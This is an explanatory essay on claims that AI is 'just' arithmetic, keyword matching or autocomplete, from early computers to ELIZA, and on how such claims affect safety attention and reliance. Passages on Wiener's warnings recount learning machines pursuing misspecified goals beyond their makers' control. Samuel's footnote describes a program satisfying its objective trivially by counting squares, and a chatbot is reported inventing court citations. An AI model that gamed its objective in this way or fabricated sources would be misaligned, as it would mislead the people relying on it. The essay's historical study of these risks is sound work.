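# Claims that AI is "just" something simpler, from the first computers to 2026, and their effect on attention to safety

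## What it means to say that an AI system is "just" something

Since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, people have responded to impressive machines by calling them "just" something simpler. The simpler thing has changed with the technology, from arithmetic and keyword matching to statistics and, for the chatbots of the 2020s, autocomplete. A deflationary claim is a statement that an AI system is "just", "only" or "merely" some simple process, made to lower the estimate of what the system is or can do. An inflationary claim overstates a system's ability, understanding or reliability. It is therefore false by definition, while a deflationary claim can be true, and often is in part.

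Most claims of both kinds now concern large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots and agents, which learn from very large amounts of text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) collects examples from journalists, critics and researchers. Some call the models "glorified autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots", a label from 2021 for a model that strings words together without reference to meaning. Others call them "superhuman reasoners" or "proto-agents".

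These opinions matter because people may act on them. They can affect safety attention, meaning the research, money, policy and professional concern given to present or future harms from AI, and how much users rely on a machine's answers. For example, a government that thinks a system is a toy has little reason to pay for tests of it. Doctors have little reason to check a system's answers if they think it is always right. Evidence is needed to show how often either happens.

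### Four steps from mechanism to danger

A deflationary claim is usually short, but anyone who uses it to dismiss a worry is making an argument with four steps:

1. A description of the mechanism: "It does arithmetic."
2. The word "just", which adds that nothing else about the system matters.
3. A conclusion about ability: "So it cannot do X."
4. A conclusion about danger: "So we need not worry."

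People who say that an AI system is "just" something often leave the listener to draw the conclusions. The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber spelled out two of them in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024). Language models are trained by next-token prediction, which means assigning probabilities to the next word or word fragment, given the text so far. If everyone believed that AI systems do only this, the three argued, it would be hard to see how such systems could threaten human existence, or how anyone could blame them for biased output.

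Grzankowski and colleagues reject the premise that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor, and part of their case concerns the word "just". A language model produces words by doing linear algebra, so a determined sceptic could call it just a number cruncher and deny that it does anything with words. Hardly anyone goes that far, so the sceptic needs a reason for stopping at tokens. Grzankowski and colleagues also compare a model that answers questions about baseball with one that gives baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact cannot explain why the baseball model can name pitchers from the 1970s but is poor at explaining how to whisk an egg. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system lacks an ability merely because a simple description fits it.

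People can sometimes validly infer from a system's mechanism that it lacks an ability. A four-function calculator, for example, cannot translate French because its mechanism only does arithmetic. But anyone who makes such an inference has to show that the mechanism rules out the ability, and calling the system "just" that mechanism does not show this.

A claim about an AI system's abilities needs further argument before it supports a claim about its danger. In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the whole pattern of saying that AI is "just" something "Justaism". He treats whether AI will surpass or threaten people as logically separate from whether it "truly thinks". When a commenter wrote that GPT only seems to interpret, learn and judge, Aaronson replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilization.

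Yet Aaronson grants one version of the inference. In *Quips are what I've got*, he told another sceptic that if models are mere parrots, and making them larger will not change that, there is little danger that they will plan to take over the world or help malicious people plan to do so. There would also be no reason for the pause in development that other sceptics had urged. This is reasonable for dangers that depend on planning, but a system can also cause harm without planning, simply by producing a wrong number where it matters.

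### A chess program and a calculator

Stockfish, a free chess program, chooses its moves with a method called alpha-beta search. It works through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on to some depth, and gives the positions at the end numerical scores. It then plays the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies as well as possible. To save time, it abandons a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined.

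IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It is fair to say that Deep Blue "just" searched and scored positions, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that it could not beat a world champion. *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, points out that Deep Blue's techniques were relatively simple. They were enough for superhuman chess but useless for identifying people in a picture of a crowd. The mechanism did limit what Deep Blue could do, but it allowed much better chess than many people had guessed. Anyone who concluded from the mechanism that Deep Blue was not dangerous was right, but only because superhuman chess by itself injures nobody.

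A low estimate of a calculator's ability is correct, but it can still be wrong to conclude that the calculator poses no danger. In July 2006 a nurse at a Canadian cancer centre used the calculator on a computer to work out the pump rate for a four-day infusion of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug. The correct rate was 1.2 millilitres an hour, which is the total dose divided by the drug's concentration, by 4 days and by 24 hours. The nurse left out the division by 24 and got 28.8. The patient received four days' worth of the drug in four hours and died three weeks later.

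*Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007), by the non-profit medication safety body ISMP Canada, found nothing wrong with the calculator's arithmetic. The pharmacy label also gave the rate per 24 hours, so the nurse took the figure 28.8 on it as confirmation. A second nurse, unable to find a calculator, checked the calculation mentally and on paper and approved it. The danger came from the combination of drug, pump, label and hurried people, and a device can contribute to such a danger even if it can do nothing remarkable.

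### Five things the claim may be about

People who argue over "just" are often arguing about different things. A claim about an AI system may concern any of five:

- Mechanism: how the system produces its output. Engineers can largely settle this from the design.
- Ability: which tasks the system can do. Only tests settle this, and the result depends on what else the system has to work with. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.
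- Mind: whether the system understands, believes or feels anything. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) the words "inflationism" and "deflationism" refer to this dispute alone.
- Danger: what harm the system could do, or help people to do, in the place where they use it.
- Trustworthiness: whether someone who acts on its output will be right often enough for the purpose at hand.

An answer to one of these questions is at most weak evidence about the next. Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office used in its branches, understood nothing, and no one thought it did. From 1999 to 2015, courts convicted people because of its errors, and by mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, The Independent reported. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, described prison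 terms, bankruptcies and broken families, and attributed them to "misplaced reliance" on the system's accuracy.

A system can also be both capable and unreliable. In the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that a chatbot had invented. The chatbot's ability to write legal prose made the inventions hard to spot.

Some people who have a low opinion of AI still take its dangers seriously. The economist Nikos Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, calls language models autoregressive parrots, meaning that they extend patterns in past text much as a forecasting formula extends a series of prices. He concludes that they cannot anticipate an idea that no one has yet expressed. The systems Lin lists are evidence against this conclusion. They pair a language model with an automatic checker and have found new mathematical constructions,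 and one of them, AlphaEvolve, improved on the best known solutions to several problems. But even if Askitas is wrong about what the models can do, his warnings about harm are worth hearing. He says the models may flood the market with text that nobody can tell from human work, and may remove the junior tasks through which people become experts.

### Folk theories and the four errors

A folk theory is an informal belief about how a technology works, which people use to decide what to expect of it. Lin stresses that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the education of the person who gives it; researchers and policymakers have folk theories too. Several slogans about language models began as careful analogies with a limited purpose and became folk theories when people repeated them as complete accounts of what the systems are. Each is still partly true, but people draw mistaken conclusions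 from it.

Such inferences can lead people to judge the risk from a system too low or too high, or to rely on it too much or too little. Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 empirical papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn against using one to measure the other. For example, a clerk may distrust the office software but have to use it anyway.

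Researchers usually measure reliance by asking a person to answer a question alone, showing them the machine's advice, and letting them answer again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this method, called the judge-advisor framework, to older research on human advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies changing a right answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, keeping that answer as correct, and keeping a wrong answer after right advice as under-reliance. Researchers can learn little from agreement alone, because a person who accepts everything from an accurate system will appear to have good judgment until the system makes a mistake.

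The same people can fail to benefit from an AI system's correct advice and be misled by its wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with the help of two AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, but in more than 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

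People can rely too much on a system they regard as simple, so deflationary claims are only loosely linked to too little reliance, and inflationary claims to too much. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave American undergraduates an on-screen calculator rigged to add 15% to the answer on two of six problems. For 1,994 minus 1,942 it displayed 60 instead of 52. Only 20 of the 94 students who used it on that problem re-entered the sum or overrode the result, and on a harder division problem only 8 of 109 did. When the researchers raised the error to 120%, so that the subtraction gave a grandmother's age as 114, about four in ten users still showed no suspicion. A chance to win a gift card for good performance did not make students more suspicious. Presumably none of them thought that the calculator understood arithmetic. They had seen calculators give correct answers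 all their lives, which was a good reason to trust calculators in general but a poor reason to accept an implausible result.

Errors about risk are harder to judge because there is no known answer to check them against. If a predicted accident doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have heeded it. A complacent estimate may have been reckless even if no accident has happened yet. The fair test is whether the evidence at the time supported the claim. Inflated claims can also distract from real risks as well as exaggerate them. Lin argues that describing models as near-persons diverts debate to premature questions about "AI rights", while describing them as parrots understates the harm from unreliability, scale and misuse.

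### When a belief counts as the cause of an error

If the director of a laboratory calls a model "just autocomplete" and the laboratory runs no safety tests on it, the director's belief may explain the lack of tests. But the laboratory may have had no money for tests, or the director may have wanted to release the model quickly and come to believe the phrase afterwards because it excused skipping them.

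An experiment is the best way to tell these apart, because researchers change the belief and then see whether behaviour follows. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people saw messages about language models, some presenting them as companions and others as machines. In two separate samples, the companion messages made people more inclined to attribute mental capacities to the models. People's reliance on the models for factual answers changed much less, although the machine messages may have reduced it where a model's answers were inconsistent. Beliefs about a machine's mind can evidently change without much change in reliance, at least after a brief message and on questions of fact.

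People may fail to benefit much from an AI system for reasons other than a belief that it is "just" autocomplete. Lin describes a randomized trial of 2024 in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone beat the doctors without it by 16 points. In a later trial with the same cases, doctor and model first made separate assessments, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Changing the order of work was enough to recover much of the benefit, so the small gain in the first trial is poor evidence that the doctors dismissed the model.

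Historians cannot rerun the past with different beliefs, so they have to look for traces of a belief's effect. A document from the time in which the decision-maker gives the belief as the reason is much stronger evidence than a slogan that was merely common at the time. A comparable institution that held a different view and acted differently is also useful evidence, as is a case where conduct changed soon after the belief did, while money and competitors stayed the same. Historians also need to rule out other explanations, such as cost, deadlines and confusing design, one at a time.

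The inquiry into the fluorouracil death is a good example of this discipline. The investigators worked backwards from the death, asking what had caused each event, and named 16 contributing factors. They separately listed five findings that were important to the patient's care but that they could not definitely link to the outcome. The causes included the nurse's unfamiliarity with the treatment and the fact that 28.8 millilitres an hour was an ordinary rate for other infusions in that clinic. The main causes of the wrong rate did not include anyone's opinion of calculators. The case shows that a very simple machine can contribute to a death, but it gives no support to the idea that the patient died because a nurse thought the machine was too simple to be dangerous.

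## "It only does what it is told": computers and the first warnings, 1945–1965

American newspapers and magazines of the late 1940s and 1950s called the first computers "giant brains" and "mechanical brains". Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the work of the historian Charles Yood, who found boxes of such coverage in IBM's archives. Reporters wrote of machines that worked tirelessly and without errors. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that nobody pays him to think, because the firm has an electronic brain for that. Some of the boasts about arithmetic were sound, though "brain" suggested much more than arithmetic. Wallace Eckert, who designed the calculator at IBM's Manhattan headquarters, said it could calculate the moon's position at six-hour intervals for the next century in under two years, a job of almost 55 years by hand.

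Edmund Berkeley's 1949 book *Giant Brains* helped to popularise the phrase "mechanical brain", but he meant less by it than his readers probably supposed. According to Communications of the ACM, he used the phrase for any machine that handles information, moves it from one part to another and has flexible control over the order of its operations. He published instructions for building one at home from two light bulbs, some relays and two paper tape readers.

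Office workers took the word more seriously and feared for their jobs. A 1961 government study of 20 companies found that only nine of 2,800 employees affected by a new computer had been laid off, though Yood adds that some firms moved people to other departments and counted on women leaving when they married or became pregnant. He suggests that the "giant brain" image was perhaps the biggest reason computers were slow to reach their potential. If so, people used computers less because they overestimated them. Yood lists other causes, such as weak technology and senior executives who would not hand over their data, and nobody has separated the effects.

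When people compared computers to brains, the builders replied that the machines only did arithmetic, very fast, according to Paul Armer, who headed the computer department at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute. That was incomplete even as a description of the hardware. A computer of 1950 could also test whether a stored number was zero and use the result to select its next instruction. One of the most impressive programs of the decade spent much of its time comparing patterns of ones and zeros that represented pieces on a board.

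### Lovelace's sentence and Turing's answer

A more careful version of the builders' reply was already a century old. In the 1830s Charles Babbage planned a mechanical general-purpose computer, the Analytical Engine, which he never completed. Ada Lovelace wrote in a memoir about it that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". People who repeat this usually say a machine can *only* do what we order. The British mathematician Alan Turing pointed out in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that her statement does not contain the word "only".

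Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the Analytical Engine and had not ruled out a later machine that learned. He added that the engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer could originate something, the engine could too, whatever Lovelace had reason to believe at the time.

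Turing then addressed the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. He admitted that a critic could attribute the surprise to him rather than to the machine. But he thought this objection assumed that someone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A programmer knows a program's rules but may not know what follows from them, which is the usual reason for running it. Turing had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies what it would return for a new number.

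Surprise is poor evidence of originality, since a faulty adding machine also produces surprising results. For safety, whether anyone foresaw a result matters far more than whether it came from the machine's originality or its user's carelessness.

Turing expected the gap between instructions and results to widen once machines learned. He proposed writing a simple "child" program and teaching it, partly by reward and punishment. The teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside the program, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He argued that a computer could learn even though fixed rules determine everything it does, because the rules for learning stay fixed while less permanent rules beneath them change. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States.

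Turing also tried to explain why people disbelieved in thinking machines. He thought they had seen thousands of machines, each ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and had generalised from them. When someone described a method by which a machine could do a supposedly impossible thing, they found the method "rather base", a reaction now known as the AI effect. He suspected that some people also reasoned that thinking machines would be dreadful, and therefore hoped and believed that they were impossible. Turing offered no evidence of how common this was. If he was right, fear led these people to a low opinion of machines, whereas the usual account is that a low opinion of machines makes people complacent.

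### How the checkers program learned

Turing said his own experiments in teaching a machine were not really successful. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a learning program for checkers (draughts) working by 1955 and showed it on television in February 1956. He described the program in detail in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), and the dispute of 1960 was about what the program did.

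The program chose its moves by the same general method as Stockfish, searching ahead and scoring the positions it reached. It always searched at least three moves ahead, and further when a capture was pending, up to a limit of 20. To score a position, it multiplied a number for each feature of the board by a weight and added the results: score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … . One feature was the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Others included mobility and control of the centre.

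Samuel added two kinds of learning to this method. In the simpler one, the program stored positions with the scores it had calculated for them. When a later three-move search ended at a stored position, the stored score already reflected three further moves, so the program was in effect searching six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played openings well and became, in Samuel's judgement, a better-than-average novice.

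The second kind changed the weights. Suppose the program scores a position at 5. After both sides move, it looks ahead from the new position and gets a score of 12. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is 7. The first score was probably too low, so the program gives more weight to the features that raised it and less to those that lowered it. When delta is negative, it does the reverse.

The program made these corrections indirectly, by keeping a running correlation for each feature between the sign of its contribution and the sign of delta. The feature with the strongest correlation received a fixed maximum weight, and the ratios between correlations set the other weights in powers of two. For example, a feature whose correlation was between three and four times another's received eight (2³) times the weight. If a feature's correlation turned negative, the program reversed the feature's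 sign. Samuel had supplied 38 features besides the piece advantage, and the program used 16 of them at a time. When a feature had had the weakest correlation eight times, the program moved it to the end of the reserve list and replaced it with the next feature on the list.

The program practised by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it out of what was presumably a dead end.

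Alpha won 16 of its first 28 games and lost 12, and its learning was erratic. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. Fairly good amateurs who played it during games 15 to 21 called it "tricky but beatable". After Samuel made the learning steadier, Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6 in a new series of 28. He concluded that in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, a program could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote it.

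Samuel was just as clear about what he had put into the program. He supplied the features himself, having tried and failed to find a satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He also fixed the sign of the piece advantage, because this defined the task. With that sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and learning would make it better at losing them.

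Samuel described a subtler problem in a footnote. The learning procedure was designed to make the score of a position agree with the score a few moves later. A program could make the scores agree perfectly by counting the squares on the board, which never changes and has nothing to do with playing well. Samuel prevented this by requiring the score to include the piece advantage.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

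Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (May 1960) used the checkers program as evidence for a warning. Wiener wrote that ordinary people believed a machine could produce only what had been put into it. They concluded that people could always interfere with a machine and change its course, and many had therefore "pooh-poohed the dangers".

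His first argument against the inference was about speed. People may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but if understanding takes longer than the machine takes to act, their criticism comes too late to be useful. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. Learning makes the problem worse, because the designer no longer understands many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. An off switch does not help someone who lacks the information to know when to use it.

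The second part of Wiener's argument concerned goals. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A learning machine trained on war games could win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. Wiener therefore advised people using any machine too fast to interrupt to make sure beforehand that the goal they give it is the one they actually want.

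Samuel replied in the same journal that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or derived from those by rules the programmer specified. He argued that thinking otherwise meant believing either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

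Despite their tone, the two men agreed that the checkers program followed its instructions and that its goal came from a person. They differed over whether this made such machines safe, and Samuel's own experiments count against him. He programmed a procedure for finding the final weights, not the weights themselves, and he learned which features mattered by reading what the machine printed. The statement that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true if it covers weights that the programmer did not know and could not have guessed, but then it gives no assurance about what will come out.

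A mishap in the second series of games shows a further weakness in Samuel's claim about intentions. For part of the tests, a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's improved scoring. The computer had not malfunctioned, but had done exactly what Samuel had written, which was not what he intended. Turing had already distinguished faults in a machine's working from false conclusions reached by a machine in perfect order. Samuel's only exception, for malfunctions, covers just the first kind of error.

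Samuel was right that the machines had no will, but most of Wiener's argument did not depend on their having one. The bottle factory has no will, and neither does a program that has learned to play give-away checkers because someone reversed a sign. But Wiener had invited the misunderstanding by comparing intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, and by taking seriously the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to control mankind. He also wrote that the learning programs "most definitely escape" from their maker's fully effective control, on the grounds that they could beat him. This was too strong, because Samuel could lose to his program and still stop it, restore an earlier set of weights or change its settings by hand, as he sometimes did.

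Wiener claimed that the belief caused people to dismiss the dangers, but he named no one who had done so, and his article is the testimony of a well-placed observer arguing a case. Samuel's reply is better evidence, because in it an expert gives the belief as his reason for rejecting a warning. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* also reproduces a newspaper page from 1960 with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". So people did use the argument to reassure the public. Nothing in the exchange shows that anyone neglected a precaution as a result.

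Wiener had once been fairly complacent himself. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) quotes a 1952 paper in which Wiener considered computers far less organised and complex than the human brain. Wiener saw no danger in them from an independent will, merely "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". He also wrongly thought they would be unable to store and process information, which later became their main use. By 1960 he had seen them learn. He still thought the brain much better at the higher kinds of reasoning, so his warning did not depend on rating the machines highly.

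Samuel called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged them largely unjustified by events. Computers had done a great deal of good by 1981, as Samuel said, but Wiener had warned about fast learning machines with badly chosen goals. Few such machines were running anything important by then, so the good record of ordinary computers was weak evidence against Wiener's argument.

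### "Man will necessarily be on top"

Samuel gave *Fortune* magazine a fuller version of his view four years after the exchange. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported that the checkers program now consistently beat him. Samuel attributed this to its memory, accuracy and speed, which let it make in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He expected machines to rewrite their own rules and design more powerful machines, but only after someone had shown them how. He thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent required more understanding than the machine would end up with, and that people would therefore stay in charge.

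This fits poorly with the 1959 paper, in which Samuel reported that he had been unable to define some of the concepts checkers experts used, and that certain useful features had turned up more or less by accident. He did not understand checkers better than the program played it, but he knew how to make a program improve, which may take much less knowledge than the resulting skill does.

He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He guessed that building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. In support, Burck cited an estimate that copying the brain's cells at 5 cents each and its connections at 1 cent each would cost more than $1 quintillion. That sum is wrong, because Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections give about $10.5 billion, roughly a hundred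 million times less. That was still a great deal of money in 1964, though less than the United States spent on sending people to the moon.

In the same article, the psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that the limits of computers were a reason for alarm. If machines really thought as people do, he said, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But he considered their intelligence shallow, because it did not grow and had no emotional basis. He thought this did not matter in technical work but became extremely important if anyone used computers for military, economic or moral decisions. A human decision-maker is supposed to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances, whereas a computer could deal only with circumstances its programmer had anticipated.

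David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had made a related case in *Science*. They feared that people would treat hard questions as routine calculations, for example by routing a highway according to physical measurements without considering how ugly it might be. They also feared that a computer's neat, decisive answers would tempt people to avoid value judgements and responsibility, and that military systems might react too fast for the officers nominally in charge to make decisions. These warnings about over-reliance apply even to a machine that does only what its programmers told it. Wiener held a similar view of ordinary users. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he described the danger as essentially "intellectual laziness" about what machines can and cannot do.

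Burck granted that only fools would ignore such warnings, but he found them one-sided and based on supposition. He expected any company that surrendered its judgement to a computer to lose out to its competitors, and he took the existence of the warnings as a sign that people would heed them. Competition is a reasonable safeguard when a firm's mistakes harm the firm itself. It gives much less protection when they harm other people, such as the branch managers later convicted on figures from the Post Office's Horizon software. His inference that people would heed the warnings is hard to accept, because many published warnings are never acted on.

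### Armer's list of bad arguments

By 1960 most of these arguments against machine intelligence were familiar, and Paul Armer collected them in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, which the early anthology *Computers and Thought* reprinted in 1963. One was the argument from superexcellence, in which a critic compares the machine with the greatest human achievements instead of with ordinary ones. One sceptic demanded a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which no human had managed either, so a machine's failure would not have shown that it was less capable than human mathematicians. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, and AI agents completed a computer-checked proof in 2026.

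*Fortune* gave another example when it discussed what it would take to program a computer to write as well as Shakespeare. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had, in a way, given one earlier. Turing quoted him as refusing to equate machine with brain until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it felt. Jefferson's demand combines a very high standard of performance with a condition about feelings that no performance could satisfy. Turing suggested an oral examination instead, like those teachers use to find out whether a pupil has understood something or learned it "parrot fashion".

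Armer's "obedient slave" is the argument that Samuel used against Wiener. In the argument from definition, the critic defines thinking so that a machine cannot do it, then presents the machine's failure to think as a finding. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon expected this to happen with creativity. They wrote that if a complex program one day produced results that surprised even its creators, people would have to call it creative or change the definition. Burck reported a fair answer from their critics, which was that any computer can produce something new and trivial, so surprise alone is too low a standard. Changing a definition is legitimate if the old one was bad, but it is an evasion if the only objection to the old one is that a machine has met it.

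Armer blamed computer makers as well as the sceptics. He thought the makers' exaggerations had driven scientists too far in the other direction. This plausibly explains the "fast arithmetic" reply, and Armer knew the people concerned, but his impression alone cannot show how many scientists changed their views for that reason.

In 1962, Samuel's program won a publicised game against Robert Nealey. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes Nealey as a state champion and the fourth-ranked player in the country. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, people exaggerated this single win over the years until it left the false impression that checkers was "solved".

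### Did IBM drop AI and tell its salesmen what to say?

A story often told about this period would, if true, be the clearest case of a company spreading a deflationary claim for its own purposes. Rozek (2014) tells it in *As I See It*, a column in a trade newsletter. In this account, Nathaniel Rochester, chief engineer of the IBM 701 computer, came back from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field of artificial intelligence got its name, saying that machines would do any work a man could do within 20 years. This frightened customers, who stopped ordering the 701. IBM announced that it would suspend AI research and sent its salesmen out to say that "computers can only do what we program them to do".

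Rozek names no source, and several details are wrong or doubtful. Simon published the 20-year forecast in the 1960s. By 1956 IBM had already replaced the 701 with the 704, so orders for the 701 could have collapsed without the conference. Research did not stop either. Samuel published his checkers results in IBM's own journal in 1959, and in 1964 he was a consultant to the company's director of research. IBM's founder, Thomas Watson Sr., had been pleased with the program, and correctly predicted that showing it would raise the share price by 15 points.

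Other parts of the story fit what is known. Yood's research confirms that the business-machine industry, worried by the "electronic brain" image, ran a full-scale public relations campaign that included testimony before Congress. In the 1960 headline, IBM experts reassure the public in much the same spirit as the alleged sales message. The IEEE biography says that Samuel did not relish the politics needed to get his research "more vigorously pursued", which suggests that IBM's management was lukewarm. IBM's people therefore probably said something of the kind to nervous customers. But it remains unproven that the company ordered a halt to AI research because of those customers, and it did not happen in the way or at the time that Rozek describes.

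Even if such a sales campaign were confirmed, it would have little bearing on safety, because the fear it addressed was unemployment. A salesman who told an office manager that the computer only followed its program was giving a poor answer to a question about jobs, since a machine that does exactly what it is told can replace a payroll clerk. It would also be unfair to treat Samuel's reply to Wiener as part of such a campaign just because he worked for IBM. He left the company in 1966 and was still defending the same view fifteen years later.

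## ELIZA, failed forecasts and the loss of funding, 1966–1987

Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Its best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, a kind of therapist who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum explained in his January 1966 paper, *ELIZA*, that a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, Weizenbaum later said that with ten more minutes' thought he might have chosen a bartender instead.

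### How ELIZA made its replies

ELIZA took its rules from a script, a list of keywords. A keyword could have a rank, and most had one or more decomposition rules, which were patterns that split a sentence into numbered parts. Each decomposition rule had several reassembly rules, which were templates for building a reply from those parts. If the program found no keyword, it gave a stock remark such as "Please go on".

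The ranks determine which keyword the program responds to. For example, "I know everybody laughed at me" contains the keywords "I" and "everybody". Weizenbaum gave "everybody" the higher rank because he thought people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind. The program can then reply with a question about who that is, instead of "You say you know everybody laughed at you".

In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The DOCTOR script turns this into a reply as follows:

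1. The program reads from the left. "Well" is not a keyword, so at the comma the program discards everything it has read.
2. "My" is a keyword of rank 2, and the program replaces it with "your". It also replaces "me" with "you". The text is now "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. The program tries the first pattern under "my", which requires "your" and then, somewhere after it, a family word such as "mother" or "brother". The script does not list "boyfriend" as a family word, so the pattern fails.
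4. The next pattern is (0 YOUR 0), where 0 stands for any number of words, including none. It cuts the text into an empty part 1, "your" as part 2, and "boyfriend made you come here" as part 3.
5. The first template for this pattern is (YOUR 3), which means the word "your" followed by part 3. The program prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

The next sentence that matches this pattern gets the next template, "Why do you say your…", so the program does not repeat a template until it has used them all.

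When "my" is the highest-ranking keyword, the program also makes and stores a second reply. At the end of the sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", which is not a keyword. The program then prints the stored reply, a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that the boyfriend made the user come. The program could have printed the same question after any word it did not recognise, though here it looks like a therapist's insight. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum pointed out that every other reply in the conversation responded only to the sentence just before it, and he called any continuity that readers saw there "entirely illusionary".

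The claim that DOCTOR was "just" keyword matching is therefore nearly true, though its rules did contain a few guesses about people, such as the one about "everybody". Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) also object that ELIZA was a sophisticated platform, not merely the simple pattern-matching therapist of popular imagination. They have a point about the design, since anyone could write a new script and versions existed in Welsh and German, but this flexibility did not give DOCTOR any understanding. Hay (2024) compared the published script with earlier drafts from Weizenbaum's archive and found that the number of stock replies to questions containing "what" had grown from three to nine. He concluded that Weizenbaum had gradually made the program better at hiding its lack of understanding.

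### Explaining a program away

Weizenbaum published ELIZA's rules to lower people's opinion of the program. He began his 1966 paper with the saying that "to explain is to explain away". Once people understand a program, he wrote, its magic crumbles, they think "I could have written that", and they move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. He thought few programs had ever needed this more than ELIZA.

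He was describing the AI effect, people's tendency to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it and they understand the method. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum credited the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT. Minsky thought that behaviour tends to look intelligent to observers until they learn how it is produced, when they feel slightly fooled and call it "merely mechanical". Weizenbaum added, with some malice, that an AI programmer's success could be measured by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they stayed fooled.

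In about 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Pamela McCorduck made the same point in her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), describing a chorus of critics who said "that's not thinking" whenever a computer managed something new.

The AI effect is a fallacy when learning how a program works gives no reason to expect it to perform worse. Someone who learns how Samuel's checkers program chose its moves has no reason to expect it to lose more games, so he is wrong if he now thinks it plays badly. If he only stops calling it intelligent, he has changed his vocabulary but learned nothing about how well it plays.

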